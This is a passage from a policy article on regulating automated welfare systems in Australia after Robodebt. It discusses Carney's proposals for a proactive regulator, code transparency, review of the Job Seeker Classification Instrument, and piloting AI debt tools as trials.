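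His alternative is a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He favours a design by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng. The regulator they propose would review individual cases on application, or automatically in high-profile matters, and continually check that systems were working as intended.

Complaints can't be the only trigger, as systems like the Job Seeker Classification Instrument show. This decades-old statistical formula sorts unemployed people into employment services with very different levels of help. Its workings are secret and its result isn't a reviewable decision, so merits review can't directly correct any of its errors. The government announced in May 2026 that it would replace the formula. Carney would let people seek review of this kind of sorting because it affects whether they can meet the conditions for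 their payments. He would not give them a separate right to seek review of the tools that select cases for fraud checks, but would have the regulator examine those tools for bias.

The most contested part of Carney's plan is its requirement that welfare systems be transparent without exception, including access to the code on request. Software companies may refuse to sell on those terms. Carney replies that the government should build its own systems, even if they cost more, and negotiate over the ones it already has or replace them. Agencies can also object that publishing the rules for selecting fraud checks would show people how to avoid them. Giving independent experts confidential access would reduce that risk and arguably still satisfy recommendation 17.1, which refers to expert scrutiny. But the woman with the debt would then have to trust the experts, because she could not examine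 the code herself.

A new regulator could also fail, as the Ombudsman did during Robodebt. The Ombudsman had strong powers but left doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Parliament has since expanded those powers and required agencies to assist. Carney doubts this will be enough, because the Royal Commission found a culture of staying on good terms with the government.

He is also sceptical of promises to consult people before a system starts. Governments often introduce automation to save money, and are unlikely to reveal a large budget saving in advance. He suggests launching such schemes as trials that officials can change in response to feedback. The Department of Finance would then have to accept that the savings might shrink. Officers could test an AI tool that raises debts on a few hundred cases and check every payslip, which could reveal an averaging error before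 it affected 10,000 people.
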